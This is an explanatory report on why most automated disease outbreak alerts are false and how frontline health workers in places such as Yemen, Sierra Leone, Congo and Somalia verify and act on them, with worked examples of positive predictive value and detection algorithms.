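# Trust in automated outbreak alerts among frontline health workers

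## Outbreak alerts, the staff who receive them, and what trust means here

Disease surveillance is the continuous collection of health reports so that authorities can find outbreaks early and respond to them. Many surveillance systems now send automated alerts, often as text messages, warning of a possible outbreak before anyone has checked for one. Most of these alerts prove false. A district health officer or clinic worker with plenty of other work usually has to check them. Whether that person acts depends partly on how much they trust the alert, and partly on things that have little to do with trust, such as fuel, pay and safe roads.

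In polio surveillance around Lake Chad, community informants carry phones with an application called AVADAR. Once a week, it plays a video on how to recognise acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden floppy weakness of the limbs caused by polio and several other conditions. When an informant reports a case, a server automatically texts the health workers who cover the area, about ten on average according to *Outcomes of the Deployment of the Auto-Visual Acute Flaccid Paralysis Detection*, an evaluation of AVADAR in Africa. The district medical officer also gets the text. *Auto Visual AFP Detection and Response (AVADAR) Improved Polio Surveillance* lists this officer's duties, which include leading the investigation and making sure it happens within 48 hours.

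The text is based on one lay person's judgement about one patient. A phone call to the informant is free, and a few questions may show that the child has a sprained ankle or has limped since birth. Otherwise, someone has to go and see the child, and the journey may take most of a day. Polio could spread if nobody goes, but an officer who does go may again find no polio. After several such trips, an officer has some reason to doubt the next text, but the 48-hour rule still applies.

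### From signal to response

AVADAR is a form of event-based surveillance, the collection of unstructured reports of anything that might threaten health. *The practice of event-based surveillance* (Balajee, Salyer and colleagues, 2021) lists the usual sources as community informants, schools, hospitals, animal health services, news outlets and social media. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics count their cases of listed diseases, typically every week, and an alert goes out when a count passes a limit. *Real-time Monitoring in Disease Outbreaks* (Ramalingam, 2016) points out that these counts arrive late because delays build up at every link between clinic and analyst, and that a list of known diseases is poorly suited to detecting a new one. Event-based reports arrive faster and cover people who never reach a clinic, but they contain far more noise.

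Some systems combine routine case counts with reports of unusual events. *Piloting a mobile early warning alert and response system* (Shimizu, Raja and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in the Sudanese states of Central and East Darfur, where the World Health Organization (WHO) and Sudan's health ministry gave clinics one phone application for both. Staff used it to submit weekly tallies of conditions such as bloody diarrhoea and jaundice, and to report events such as a cluster of unexplained deaths or a die-off of animals.

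A signal is a raw report or pattern, from any source, that might indicate a health threat. Staff discard duplicates and irrelevant reports, then verify the rest by phone, visit, record review or laboratory test. A verified signal becomes an event. Staff then judge how dangerous the event is to determine the response, which can range from routine care at the local clinic to a vaccination campaign.

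WHO's *Early Warning Alert and Response in Emergencies* (2022), a manual for surveillance in wars and disasters, sets a target of 24 hours for verification and another 48 for risk assessment. The checks it recommends are mostly common sense, such as whether the source knows about health, whether independent sources have reported the same thing, and whether the clinical details are consistent. Staff classify each signal as true, false or undetermined, and keep undetermined signals open while they look for more information. As a result, officers sometimes establish that a signal is false only after a delay, or never do.

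A worked example in the manual shows that a response may have to start when little is certain. A community health worker phones a hotline to report that four adults with watery diarrhoea have died in three days. The deaths were in two neighbouring households in a crowded settlement of displaced people that has doubled in size in a month. The district team suspects cholera. The people there have had no outbreak in five years and no vaccination, and the nearby clinics could not cope with many cases. After a few hours' discussion, and with no laboratory result given, the team rates the event as high risk.

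Who receives the message varies with the system. During the West African Ebola epidemic, volunteers in Sierra Leonean villages phoned a local supervisor, who, according to Ramalingam, typically rode by motorcycle to the district response centre, which then sent a team to verify the report. An evaluation found that fewer than 60 percent of the representatives of district partner organisations could explain the system's basic structure, which is a weak basis for trust. Local staff do more of the work in Vietnam. In *Testing early warning and response systems through a full-scale exercise in Vietnam*, the staff of commune health stations had to triage and verify signals themselves before notifying the district. In *Electronic surveillance of outbreaks in Lebanon*, a central team ran the early warning system and passed possible alerts to local teams for checking.

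Verification can take many people. *Ebola haemorrhagic fever outbreak in Masindi District, Uganda* reports that surveillance officers worked in pairs on motorbikes near the main town, while each team for the more distant villages took four officers, a driver and a four-wheel-drive vehicle.

The word "alert" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In WHO's manual, an alert is an event that staff have already verified and judged to need a response. In the Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response strategy, which WHO's African office proposed for its region, it is the first warning sign, before any check. The unchecked warning matters here because staff don't have to take a verified outbreak on trust.

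### What the automation does

Most of the automation in these systems is simple. Yemen's national electronic Disease Early Warning System (eDEWS) has a set threshold for each disease. Clinics enter their weekly counts, the software compares each count with the threshold, and if the count reaches it, texts go to the responsible staff at district, governorate and national level at once (Dureab, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020, *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*). For the most feared diseases, the threshold can be a single case. The Darfur pilot also used a moving limit of twice the average of the previous three weeks, so a clinic averaging four cases would trigger an alert at eight. An officer can redo these calculations on paper.

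With a statistical test, the software estimates from past data how many cases to expect in a given place and week and how much that number normally varies, then raises an alert when the actual count is unusually high. Ten cases might be normal in the rainy season but trigger an alert in the dry season. The officer who receives the alert usually can't reproduce the calculation, but the idea behind it is fairly easy to explain.

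AI is used mainly where the source material is text. Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, a platform that WHO built with the European Union and other partners, collects online news and similar sources, which users can filter by disease, place or search terms, or with machine learning. The users are mostly analysts in national and international offices, who read the filtered reports and decide what to pursue. A district officer may never see the software and may hear only that national officials want a rumour checked. In that case, the officer's trust is probably in the office that called.

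AVADAR automates less than any of these. A person spots the paralysed child, and the server only forwards the report.

### Four outcomes and three measures

An alert system can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | Outbreak under way | No outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **System raises an alert** | Real alert | False alert |
| **System stays silent** | Missed outbreak | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of real outbreaks for which the system raises an alert. Specificity is the share of outbreak-free situations in which it raises no alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that correspond to real outbreaks, and it falls as outbreaks become rarer even if the system does not change.

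PPV comes closest to what frontline staff experience, because they see only the alerts. Officers remember a trip wasted on a false alert, but they don't notice when the system is correctly silent. A missed outbreak may be discovered weeks later in another district, or never. A manager in the capital may care much more about sensitivity, and can be pleased with a system that exasperates district staff.

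Balajee and colleagues describe a pilot project that shows how much the two views can differ. To catch cholera early, its designers defined a signal as anyone who passes three abundant liquid stools in a day. One district produced 1,500 such signals in a year, and investigators found no cholera. PPV for cholera was zero, and sensitivity could not be calculated because there were no known cases. Other projects have used a narrower definition, severe dehydration or death from watery diarrhoea in anyone aged five or over. That should greatly reduce false alarms, but it misses mild cases and children under five.

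These measures also depend on what counts as "real". Dureab and colleagues report that the Yemeni system sent 2,075 text alerts in 2013 and that staff verified 1,561 of them as true, a PPV of 75 percent. Only six outbreaks were confirmed that year. "True" here seems to mean roughly that the patients fitted the case definition and that their number had reached the threshold, which is not enough to confirm an outbreak. One outbreak can set off many alerts, so dividing six by 2,075 would be unfair too. But an officer who had heard that three in four alerts were true, and had then seen almost no outbreaks, could reasonably feel misled.

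### Trust, compliance and reliance

Trust is an attitude. A person who trusts an alert expects it to be right often enough to be worth some effort or risk. Researchers can ask people about this, but studies of working systems mostly record two kinds of behaviour instead, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, for example by phoning or visiting the clinic or taking a sample. Reliance is not looking for an outbreak when the system has raised no alert. A nurse who sees three children with the same rash in a week and does not investigate because no alert has come is relying on the system.

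Compliance and reliance don't always go together. An officer tired of false alerts may ignore the texts but still assume that no alert means no outbreak. Surveillance records show compliance fairly well, since they date both the alert and its verification. They show almost nothing about reliance, because no one records the visits that officers don't think to make when there is no alert.

Whether staff act on an alert does not reliably show whether they trust it, because an officer who believes an alert may still not investigate it if the work is unpaid or the roads are dangerous. In 2016 the Yemeni system sent out many alerts for acute watery diarrhoea in Al Baidha governorate, several weeks before the authorities declared a cholera outbreak in the capital, Sana'a. Staff did not verify them in time, so the early warning went unused. The informants whom Dureab and colleagues interviewed attributed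 the slow verification to the war, the collapse of health infrastructure, insecurity and the fact that many health staff were going unpaid. The paper does not report anyone blaming doubt about the alerts, but this is weak evidence that doubt played no part, because only 11 of the 20 people invited agreed to an interview, and most of them were managers or officials with some stake in the system.

Staff can also act on alerts they doubt. In *Contribution of Auto-Visual AFP Detection and Reporting (AVADAR) on polio surveillance*, a study of a 21-month pilot in South Sudan, local officers investigated 577 of 578 alerts within 48 hours, closely supervised by county staff. That figure mostly measures compliance with the programme's requirements, not trust, since the officers might have expected most trips to come to nothing. China's system for hand, foot and mouth disease, a common childhood infection,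 creates similar pressure. According to *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China*, the health professional who receives a text warning reviews the cases and judges whether an outbreak is likely before deciding on a field visit. The decision is left to that person's discretion, but they must record each step in web forms that senior epidemiologists can inspect, which gives a doubtful officer a reason to act anyway.

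### Where the evidence comes from

Direct evidence on trust in outbreak alerts is thin. The Yemeni evaluation measured acceptability, defined as the willingness of health workers and partner organisations to take part in the system, and inferred it largely from how regularly clinics sent in their reports. But a clinic can report every week even if its staff think the resulting alerts are useless. The Darfur evaluation measured the completeness, timeliness and coverage of reporting, but did not measure whether staff believed the alerts. Conclusions about trust therefore have to draw on three bodies of research, none of which quite fits the subject.

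Evaluations of outbreak systems study frontline staff responding to real alerts and facing real obstacles. They can show how many alerts staff checked, how quickly, and what they found. They seldom show why an officer did not follow up on an alert, and they rarely compare similar districts under different alert rules, so it is hard to establish cause and effect.

Research on clinical alerts, such as hospital software warnings about drug interactions or deteriorating patients, covers health workers under pressure and far more decisions than research on outbreak alerts. The software often logs each decision, so researchers can follow how responses change as alerts accumulate. But a doctor already has the patient's record open and can dismiss a warning with one click, whereas checking an outbreak alert can take a day of travel.

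Laboratory experiments and studies of other warnings, such as storm forecasts, provide the best evidence about cause and effect. In the laboratory, researchers vary only how often the alarm is false and watch what people do. Many experiments also ask participants how much they trust the system, so researchers can compare trust with behaviour. The participants are often students, who lose a few points in a simulated task if they choose wrongly.

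## Why most outbreak alerts are false

Most outbreak alerts are false mainly because outbreaks are rare. A surveillance system checks thousands of case counts when there is no outbreak, and if it raises an alert for even a small share of them, false alerts outnumber real ones. Poorly chosen rules and messy data make this worse, but a good rule with clean data would still produce mostly false alerts.

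### The arithmetic

PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is how often real outbreaks occur among all the situations the system checks:

PPV = R ÷ (R + F)

R = sensitivity × base rate

F = (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

R is the rate of real alerts and F is the rate of false alerts. *Using Bayes' Rule to Define the Value of Evidence from Syndromic Surveillance*, a paper on monitoring animal disease, uses the base rate as the prior probability that an outbreak is under way in a given week.

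Suppose a district has 50 clinics that each report weekly on 10 diseases (all numbers here are invented). The system then follows 500 series of counts and checks 26,000 weekly counts a year. Suppose also that 26 of those counts contain the start of an outbreak, a base rate of 0.1 percent, and that the detection rule has 80 percent sensitivity and 97 percent specificity.

| | Outbreak starts | No outbreak | Total |
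|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 21 | 779 | 800 |
| **No alert** | 5 | 25,195 | 25,200 |
| **Total** | 26 | 25,974 | 26,000 |

The district gets about 15 alerts a week, and 2.6 percent of them are real (the positive predictive value, or PPV). An officer who checked them all would find about 37 false alerts for each real one.

Better sensitivity barely helps. A rule that caught every outbreak would add five real alerts a year and raise PPV to 3.2 percent. Raising specificity to 99.5 percent would help much more, cutting false alerts to about 130 a year and raising PPV to 14 percent. Half the alerts would be real only if specificity reached about 99.92 percent, and a rule that strict would probably miss many outbreaks.

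The share of alerts that are false depends largely on the base rate, but the number of false alerts also depends on how many series the system tests. In the district, 500 series, each with a 3 percent chance of a false alert every week, produce an average of 15 false alerts a week. If the health ministry adds ten diseases that almost never cause outbreaks, the district will get about 15 more false alerts a week and hardly any more real ones, even though the alert rule is the same.

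Burkom, Loschen and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic Surveillance System for the Early Notification of Community-Based Epidemics (ESSENCE)*, describe the software that most US states use to monitor emergency department visits. They warn that splitting the data by clinical category, age group and region can cause excessive alerts because it requires so many tests. England's public health agency analysed more than 12,000 data series a day, according to Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*. With that many series, a test that wrongly raised an alert once in 200 tries would still produce about 60 false alerts a day.

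Yemen's eDEWS grew from 98 clinics reporting on 16 diseases in 2013 to 1,982 clinics reporting on 31 diseases by the end of 2017, which makes about 39 times as many clinic-disease series. Dureab and colleagues report that yearly alerts rose 61-fold over the same period, to 126,555. War and cholera must account for some of the increase, but most of it is about what one would expect from testing more series.

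Results from China's system for hand, foot and mouth disease resemble those in the invented district. *Hand, foot and mouth disease in China* gives a sensitivity of 92.7 percent and a specificity of 95.0 percent over two years, in which the system sent county staff 106,005 text alerts (called "warning signals" in the study). The specificity implies that about 104,000 of these came on days with no recorded outbreak in the county, so the PPV was about 2 percent. The study partly attributes the false alerts to the disease itself, because more than 99.6 percent of cases were sporadic, meaning that they belonged to no outbreak, and a few unconnected cases close together can look like the start of one. *Epidemic features affecting the performance of outbreak detection algorithms* reports the same pattern across the Chinese system, which performed worst for diseases with many cases and few outbreaks.

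Most alerts can be false even at a single site. *Assessing 3 Outbreak Detection Algorithms in an Electronic Syndromic Surveillance System* lists one outbreak in three years aboard a Peruvian navy ship. Sensitivity was 100 percent and specificity 97.4 percent, but PPV was only 20 percent, which is what one real alert and four false ones would give.

### How the detection rules work

The four most common kinds of alert rule differ mainly in how they define a normal count. All four use ordinary arithmetic or statistics, not AI.

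A fixed limit, like those in Yemen, needs only the current count, not past data, so it suits new systems and rare, severe diseases. *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* reports that China uses fixed limits for its severe, uncommon diseases and statistical rules for the common ones. But a fixed limit ignores what is usual for the place and season. With a limit of five cases of bloody diarrhoea, a small health post might trigger no alert during an outbreak, while a city hospital might trigger one every week of the rainy season. Where the limit is a single case, one wrong diagnosis can trigger a false alert. Yemeni informants told Dureab and colleagues that case definitions were poorly understood and that patients who visited several clinics were counted at each one.

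The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), developed at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, uses a moving average. In the daily form of its C2 version, the software takes the seven counts from nine to three days ago and works out their mean and standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. It skips the last two days so that a growing outbreak does not raise its own baseline. Then it calculates a z-score:

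z = (current count − mean) ÷ standard deviation

An alert goes out if the z-score is above 3. The C3 version adds up the amounts by which the last three days' z-scores exceed 1, and the usual limit for that sum is 2. China set the limit at 1.3 for hand, foot and mouth disease, which makes the rule more sensitive and partly explains the large number of text alerts.

Small counts cause problems for this formula. Suppose a clinic has recorded 2, 0, 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1 cases. The mean is 1.4 and the standard deviation about 1, so it takes five cases to trigger an alert. A quieter clinic with 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0 has a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.38, so two unrelated children with a rash on the same day would trigger an alert. If all seven counts are zero, the formula divides by zero, and the programmers have to set a minimum by hand.

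A week of history also doesn't show seasonal patterns, so the normal start of an influenza season can trigger alerts in many clinics at once. Counts vary by day of the week too. Noufaily and colleagues explain that English family doctors report only on weekdays, with peaks around Monday and Friday, while out-of-hours services see almost double their usual volume at weekends. A rule that compared each Monday with the average of the previous week would flag many ordinary Mondays, so they used rolling seven-day totals in EARS instead of daily counts.

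A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can detect slow rises that would not stand out in any single week. The software turns each count into a z-score, subtracts a fixed allowance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. It sends an alert when the total passes a limit. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* (Bédubourg and Le Strat, 2017) used an allowance of 1.04 and a limit of 2.26. With these settings, a count that stays 1.5 standard deviations above normal adds 0.46 a week and triggers an alert in the fifth week, whereas a rule that needs a z-score of 3 would never trigger one. But the total also accumulates errors in the expected count. If a clinic starts serving more people and the software still uses the old expected count, each ordinary week adds a little to the total until an alert goes out.

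The Farrington method needs the most data. Public health authorities in England and Wales have used a version of it since the early 1990s, and Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks*, describe how it works. The software fits a regression to five years of weekly counts, which gives an expected count that allows for the time of year and any long-term trend. Past weeks with unusually high counts get less weight, so that old outbreaks do not pass for normal. The software also calculates an upper limit that an outbreak-free week should exceed only about once in 200 times, and then a score:

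exceedance score = (current count − expected count) ÷ (upper limit − expected count)

A score of 1 or more triggers an alert. If the expected count is 6, the upper limit is 14 and laboratories report 16 cases, the score is 1.25. To avoid alerts about tiny numbers, the method gives no alert if there were fewer than five cases in the past four weeks. The original version still gave too many false alerts, mainly because it discounted high past counts too heavily and drew on too few past weeks. A more basic limitation is that a clinic that opened last year lacks the five years of history the method uses.

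Bédubourg and Le Strat tested 21 methods on simulated weekly counts in which 6.2 percent of weeks belonged to an outbreak. The last column below gives the methods' PPV at the invented district's base rate of 0.1 percent, calculated from their sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV in the simulation | PPV at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARS C2 | 38.8% | 92.4% | 25.1% | 0.5% |
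| CUSUM | 75.4% | 52.7% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Original Farrington | 29.0% | 97.7% | 45.0% | 1.2% |
| Improved Farrington | 20.5% | 99.0% | 58.3% | 2.0% |

Sensitivity here means the share of outbreak weeks with an alert. When outbreaks are counted instead of weeks, the improved Farrington method raised at least one alert in 43.3 percent of outbreaks, so the trade-off for its few false alerts was missing more than half the outbreaks.

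In the simulation, both Farrington versions also produced more false alerts than intended. The intended rate was 0.5 percent of outbreak-free weeks, but the improved version produced false alerts in 1.0 percent and the original in 2.3 percent. Across all methods, false alerts were 2.75 times as common in series with a long-term upward trend, after adjustment for other features of the data.

CUSUM's high false alert rate, 44 percent of outbreak-free weeks, is probably due more to the default settings than to the method. Bédubourg and Le Strat caution that their results depend on tuning. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that CUSUM rules identified a high proportion of outbreaks of this mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia, with relatively few false alarms, when judged against epidemiologists' opinions after the fact.

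Simple rules can also miss many outbreaks and still raise false alerts. *Epidemic surveillance in a low resource setting*, an evaluation of a system in the Solomon Islands, found that its algorithm detected 11.8 percent of outbreaks that caused a small rise in clinic visits and 40.5 percent of those that caused a very large one. The algorithm's false alert rate was 10.8 percent. It was less likely to detect outbreaks at clinics whose counts normally varied more.

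### When reports rise and disease does not

All of these rules work on reports, which can increase for reasons unrelated to infection, such as delays. The Farrington method usually counts cases by the date of the report, so a laboratory that clears a month's backlog in one week can create an apparent outbreak. While the backlog builds, a real outbreak could go unnoticed. Enki and colleagues left out the last 26 weeks of their English data because late reports made those weeks unreliable, but an officer who has to act this week can't leave out recent data.

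New tests have a similar effect. Some organisms appear in the English data only in later years because the laboratory tests used a decade earlier could not identify them. When a laboratory adopts a test that can, the count rises from zero even if the organism has been common all along.

Changes in how hospitals record visits can also shift the counts. Early versions of ESSENCE grouped visits by diagnosis codes, which hospitals often assign late and with billing in mind. Later versions used staff's free-text notes on why the patient came, so that "nausea" or "vomiting" put a visit in the gastrointestinal group. A hospital that changed its intake form could suddenly raise or lower that group's count.

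### False alerts from event-based reports

Reports from villagers, health workers and the media usually involve no count to test, so their false alerts have different causes. Broad definitions are probably the largest. The pilot project that treated three liquid stools in a day as a sign of cholera found no cholera, because diarrhoea is common and cholera is not. Statistical alerts have the same base-rate problem, but here a villager applies the test.

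*Effectiveness of dynamic epidemic intelligence networks for early detection and intervention* (Zhang, 2026), a review of 34 studies, lists a positive predictive value of 5.6 percent for community reports of Ebola in Sierra Leone and 48.8 percent for community reports of priority diseases in Ghana. Part of the gap may be because volunteers looking for Ebola have to report illnesses and deaths that mostly have other causes, while a report in Ghana could prove true for any of several diseases.

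Some reports come from rumours and were never accurate, such as a story of deaths in the next village that has changed with each retelling. If a volunteer, a nurse and a local radio station all report the same death, the district gets three signals, and an officer may mistake these duplicates for independent confirmation. Old news is hard to filter out because an article about last year's outbreak names the same disease and place as an article about a new one would.

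Software that monitors the media can add to the false alerts. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* applied EARS and similar algorithms to the daily number of news documents about each disease in each country. Such a system detects unusual press coverage, and an infected celebrity could easily generate more articles than an epidemic in a remote district.

Specificity is impossible to calculate for most event-based reports because nobody records when a villager sees nothing worth reporting. Evaluators therefore mostly rely on positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that correspond to real events.

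### What counts as a false alert

Calculating positive predictive value (PPV) requires telling false alerts from real ones, which is often difficult. In Yemen, an alert should count as a true positive only after laboratory confirmation, but the country has too few laboratories, so the published figures rest mostly on case definitions. Measured this way, PPV reached 95 percent in 2017, when five outbreaks were detected.

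An alert can also be false when the cases are real but there is no outbreak. China's dengue system compares the number of cases in the past seven days with the median for similar periods in the previous three years, a deliberately low threshold. *Evaluation of the Performance of a Dengue Outbreak Detection Tool for China* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system caught all 30 recorded outbreaks. These happened in four provinces, but the system sent alerts in 11, probably because travellers had brought the infection home. A local officer might reasonably want to know about those cases, but the alerts still count as false in the statistics.

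The opposite error occurs when nobody confirms a real outbreak. The Chinese studies count an outbreak as real only if local staff recorded it, so any alert for an unrecorded outbreak counts as false. Some outbreaks probably never reached the records, according to the study of hand, foot and mouth disease. Staff in that study judged only 2.2 percent of the alerts worth a field visit. If an officer wrongly dismissed an alert without a visit, it would count as false unless the outbreak came to light some other way.

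Because the definitions differ so much, an average PPV means little. Zhang's review pools several systems and estimates a PPV of 36 percent, with a confidence interval from 14 to 66 percent. The estimate drops to 26 percent without Yemen's 2017 figure. A single reviewer selected the studies and extracted the data, which adds some risk of error. The review also gives the Chinese system a PPV of about 24 percent, which matches the 573 outbreaks that staff confirmed among the 2,361 alerts they had already judged worth a visit. Across all the alerts texted to county staff, there was about one confirmed outbreak for every 185 alerts.

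## What becomes of alerts in deployed surveillance systems

The share of alerts that staff check varies widely. Teams in eastern Congo investigated more than 99 percent of Ebola alerts between 2018 and 2020, while staff in Somalia verified 2 percent of their alerts in 2017. The evaluations behind such figures are retrospective and based on a system's own records, usually without a comparison group, and they define a true alert in different ways. None of them describes using AI. The alerts came from villagers and health workers who reported what they had seen, or from software that compared clinic counts with thresholds.

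### Vietnam and Ethiopia

In September 2016, Vietnam's health ministry and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began piloting event-based surveillance in 4 of the country's 63 provinces. Village health workers, teachers, traditional healers and other residents reported unusual illness to their commune health station. Staff there discarded rumours and harmless reports and passed the rest to the district as signals. *Event-Based Surveillance at Community and Healthcare Facilities, Vietnam, 2016–2017* (Clara, Do and colleagues, 2018) reports that the stations had passed on 2,520 signals by May 2017. District staff verified 176 of these (7 percent) as events, and district or provincial staff responded to all of them. Because the stations had already discarded some reports, the share of residents' reports that proved real was presumably lower than 7 percent.

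One of the real events was first reported by a village health worker, who heard that two people had diarrhoea and vomiting after a wedding meal and phoned the commune station within 30 minutes. Investigators found 93 more people with symptoms, 38 of whom were hospitalised, and the response began within three hours. An officer tired of false reports might well have left a report of only two cases until the next day.

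In Doolo, a zone of Ethiopia's Somali Region where many people herd livestock, the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) collected signals by phone and at meetings in tea rooms. Baertlein, Dubad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a multi-component early warning system for pastoralist populations*, followed 1,010 signals from February 2019 to January 2021. MSF supervisors who knew the communities removed signals that were clearly not health events, which left 265. An epidemiologist verified 168 of these as events, often by phone. Teams then visited to assess the risk of 119 events and judged that 58 needed a response. The paper uses "alert" only for these 58 events. MSF responded to 29 of them.

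Of the signals, 17 percent were real, and 6 percent were real and serious enough to need action. The paper gives an overall positive predictive value of 14 percent, but that matches only the reports from community informants, of which 129 of 916 were verified. Some kinds of report were much more reliable than others. The epidemiologist verified 26 of the informants' 54 reports of suspected measles, but only 1 of their 150 reports of deaths.

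Staff verified 81 percent of signals within 24 hours but assessed the risk of only about 40 percent of events within the 48-hour target, probably because they could verify signals by phone but had to make a visit to assess risk. For community reports that led to a response, the median wait was nine days.

### Ebola alerts in Sierra Leone and Congo

Sierra Leone set up its network of village volunteers late in the West African epidemic. *Assessment of Community Event–Based Surveillance for Ebola Virus Disease, Sierra Leone, 2015* (Ratnayake, Crowe and colleagues, 2016) reports 12,126 alerts from nine districts between 27 February and 30 September 2015. Of these, 86 percent were for deaths. Local supervisors and health officers, who made the first check, passed 93 percent of the alerts on to the district Ebola centres. Only 287 of the people reported met the definition of a suspected, probable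 or confirmed case, and 16 of those had Ebola.

The paper reports a PPV of 6 percent (16 of 287), which is also the figure for Sierra Leone in Zhang's review. But the 287 are the people left after investigators had ruled out nearly everyone else. Among all alerts, the share was 0.13 percent, or about one Ebola patient per 760 alerts.

During the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the town of Beni and two neighbouring health zones had a much better-staffed system, with a free phone line that ran day and night and teams that visited patients. *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease* (Keita, Lucaccioni and colleagues, 2021) reports that the teams investigated all but 434 of the 194,768 alerts. They validated 30,728 as suspected cases, of which 801 were confirmed and 3 were classed as probable, or one confirmed or probable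 case for every 242 alerts.

Keita and colleagues report a positive predictive value (PPV) of 49.4 percent. Of the 30,724 validated alerts they could classify, 15,163 involved patients who met the written definition of a suspected case. The PPV therefore measures how closely the investigators' judgements matched the definition, and gives very little information about how many patients had Ebola. The usual accuracy measures were hard to obtain because, as the paper explains, testing everyone who triggered an alert was not feasible. The paper's numbers do allow a more familiar calculation, in which confirmed and probable cases made up 2.6 percent of validated alerts.

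Keita and colleagues describe Beni's positive predictive value (PPV) of 49.4 percent as several times higher than Sierra Leone's. The comparison isn't fair because the two figures use different denominators, and the choice of denominator changes which system looks more accurate. Calculated by Sierra Leone's method, Beni's PPV is 2.6 percent, compared with 6 percent for Sierra Leone. As a share of all alerts, Beni's is higher, at 0.41 percent compared with 0.13 percent.

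The same method gave a sensitivity of 84.6 percent, meaning that investigators validated the alerts for that share of the people who met the definition. They dismissed the alerts for the other 2,764. The protocol directed the living patients among them to ordinary clinics for free care, not to isolation and testing.

Further north, in Mambasa, community health workers visited each household about every three days. *Strengthening community-based surveillance* (OKeeffe, Takahashi and colleagues, 2023) covers two parts of the zone between November 2019 and March 2020. The health workers raised 6,583 alerts. Investigators checked 6,410 and validated 190 of those (3 percent) as suspected cases. No Ebola was spreading in either area at the time, so apparently none of the 190 was a real case.

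Investigators came to validate a smaller share of alerts partly because the definition of an alert changed. Until January 2020, a living person triggered an alert only if they had unexplained bleeding or a fever that did not respond to treatment. After a new cluster of cases in the zone, health officials widened the definition to include any illness. Across all sources of alerts, the share that investigators validated fell from an average of 18.9 percent to 8.8 percent.

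### Somalia's figures

Somalia's Early Warning Alert and Response Network covers 15 diseases and conditions, most of them far more common than Ebola. Health workers report through a phone application, and officers at state level check what comes in. Lubogo, Karanja and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the electronic Early Warning and Response Network (EWARN) system*, give these figures:

| Year | Alerts detected | Verified | Investigated | True | PPV |
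|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10,617 | 211 (2.0%) | 42 | 3 | 7.1% |
| 2018 | 22,067 | 968 (4.4%) | 397 | 68 | 17.1% |
| 2019 | 22,068 | 968 (4.4%) | 117 | 18 | 15.4% |
| 2020 | 10,828 | 3,731 (34.5%) | 236 | 23 | 9.7% |

The rows for 2018 and 2019 can hardly both be right. The number of alerts differs by one, and the number verified is identical. Yet the same paper shows reports of influenza-like illness nearly doubling between those years, while total consultations fell by a fifth. Someone probably copied one year's figures into the other, and the paper gives no way to tell which year is correct. The number of investigations does differ, so the PPVs for the two years may be sound. The four-year total and the overall verification rate of 9 percent are unreliable, but the rise from 2.0 percent in 2017 to 34.5 percent in 2020 does not depend on the doubtful rows. (The paper's abstract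 puts the 2020 figure at 52.6 percent, which its own counts do not support.)

Lubogo and colleagues define PPV as confirmed cases out of all alerts reported, but their overall figure of 14.1 percent is 112 true alerts out of the 792 that staff investigated. Out of all 65,580 alerts, it would be 0.17 percent. Neither number gives the true share, because nobody knows how many of the uninvestigated alerts were real.

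Verifying an alert seems to involve much less than investigating it. Staff investigated 41 percent of the alerts they had verified in 2018 but only 6 percent in 2020, and they carried out fewer field investigations in 2020. The large improvement in verification was therefore an improvement in the first check.

### How the results compare

The table gives each study's own count of true alerts, the percentage it reports, and the percentage of all alerts or signals received.

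| Place and dates | Alerts or signals received | True | What the study counted as true | Percentage reported | Percentage of all received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 2016–2017 | 2,520 | 176 | Signal that the district verified as an event | 7% of 2,520 | 7.0% |
| Doolo, Ethiopia, 2019–2021 | 1,010 | 168 | Signal that the epidemiologist verified as an event | 14% of 916 | 16.6% |
| Sierra Leone, 2015 | 12,126 | 16 | Confirmed Ebola case | 6% of 287 | 0.13% |
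| Beni, Congo, 2018–2020 | 194,768 | 15,163 | Validated alert that also met the written definition of a suspected case | 49.4% of 30,724 | 7.8% |
| Mambasa, Congo, 2019–2020 | 6,583 | 190 | Alert that investigators validated as a suspected case | 3.0% of 6,410 | 2.9% |
| Somalia, 2017–2020 | 65,580 | 112 | Alert that proved authentic on investigation | 14.1% of 792 | 0.17% |

Most of the differences in the last column come from how each system defined success and how much staff investigated. Vietnam counted a cluster of chickenpox as a success, while Sierra Leone counted only Ebola, so the gap between Vietnam's 7 percent and Sierra Leone's 0.13 percent does not mean that Vietnamese villagers were 50 times better at reporting.

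Pooling such figures adds a further problem, because the average depends heavily on the method. Zhang obtained the 36 percent average with a method that allows for real differences between systems. A method that assumes one true value for all systems, and so lets the largest datasets dominate, gave 87 percent. Most of the gap is probably due to Yemen's very large number of alerts, nearly all of them labelled true.

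### Yemen, Darfur and eastern Chad

The PPV of Yemen's system is based mostly on case definitions, but the system's records are more informative about how quickly staff verified alerts. In 2016 it issued 3,721 alerts for diseases that require action within 24 hours. Dureab and colleagues found that staff verified 21 percent of them in that time, another 42 percent within 48 hours and 21 percent later, while the remaining 16 percent had no date. Interviewees said that the system's rapid expansion had added to the burden on staff and delayed verification.

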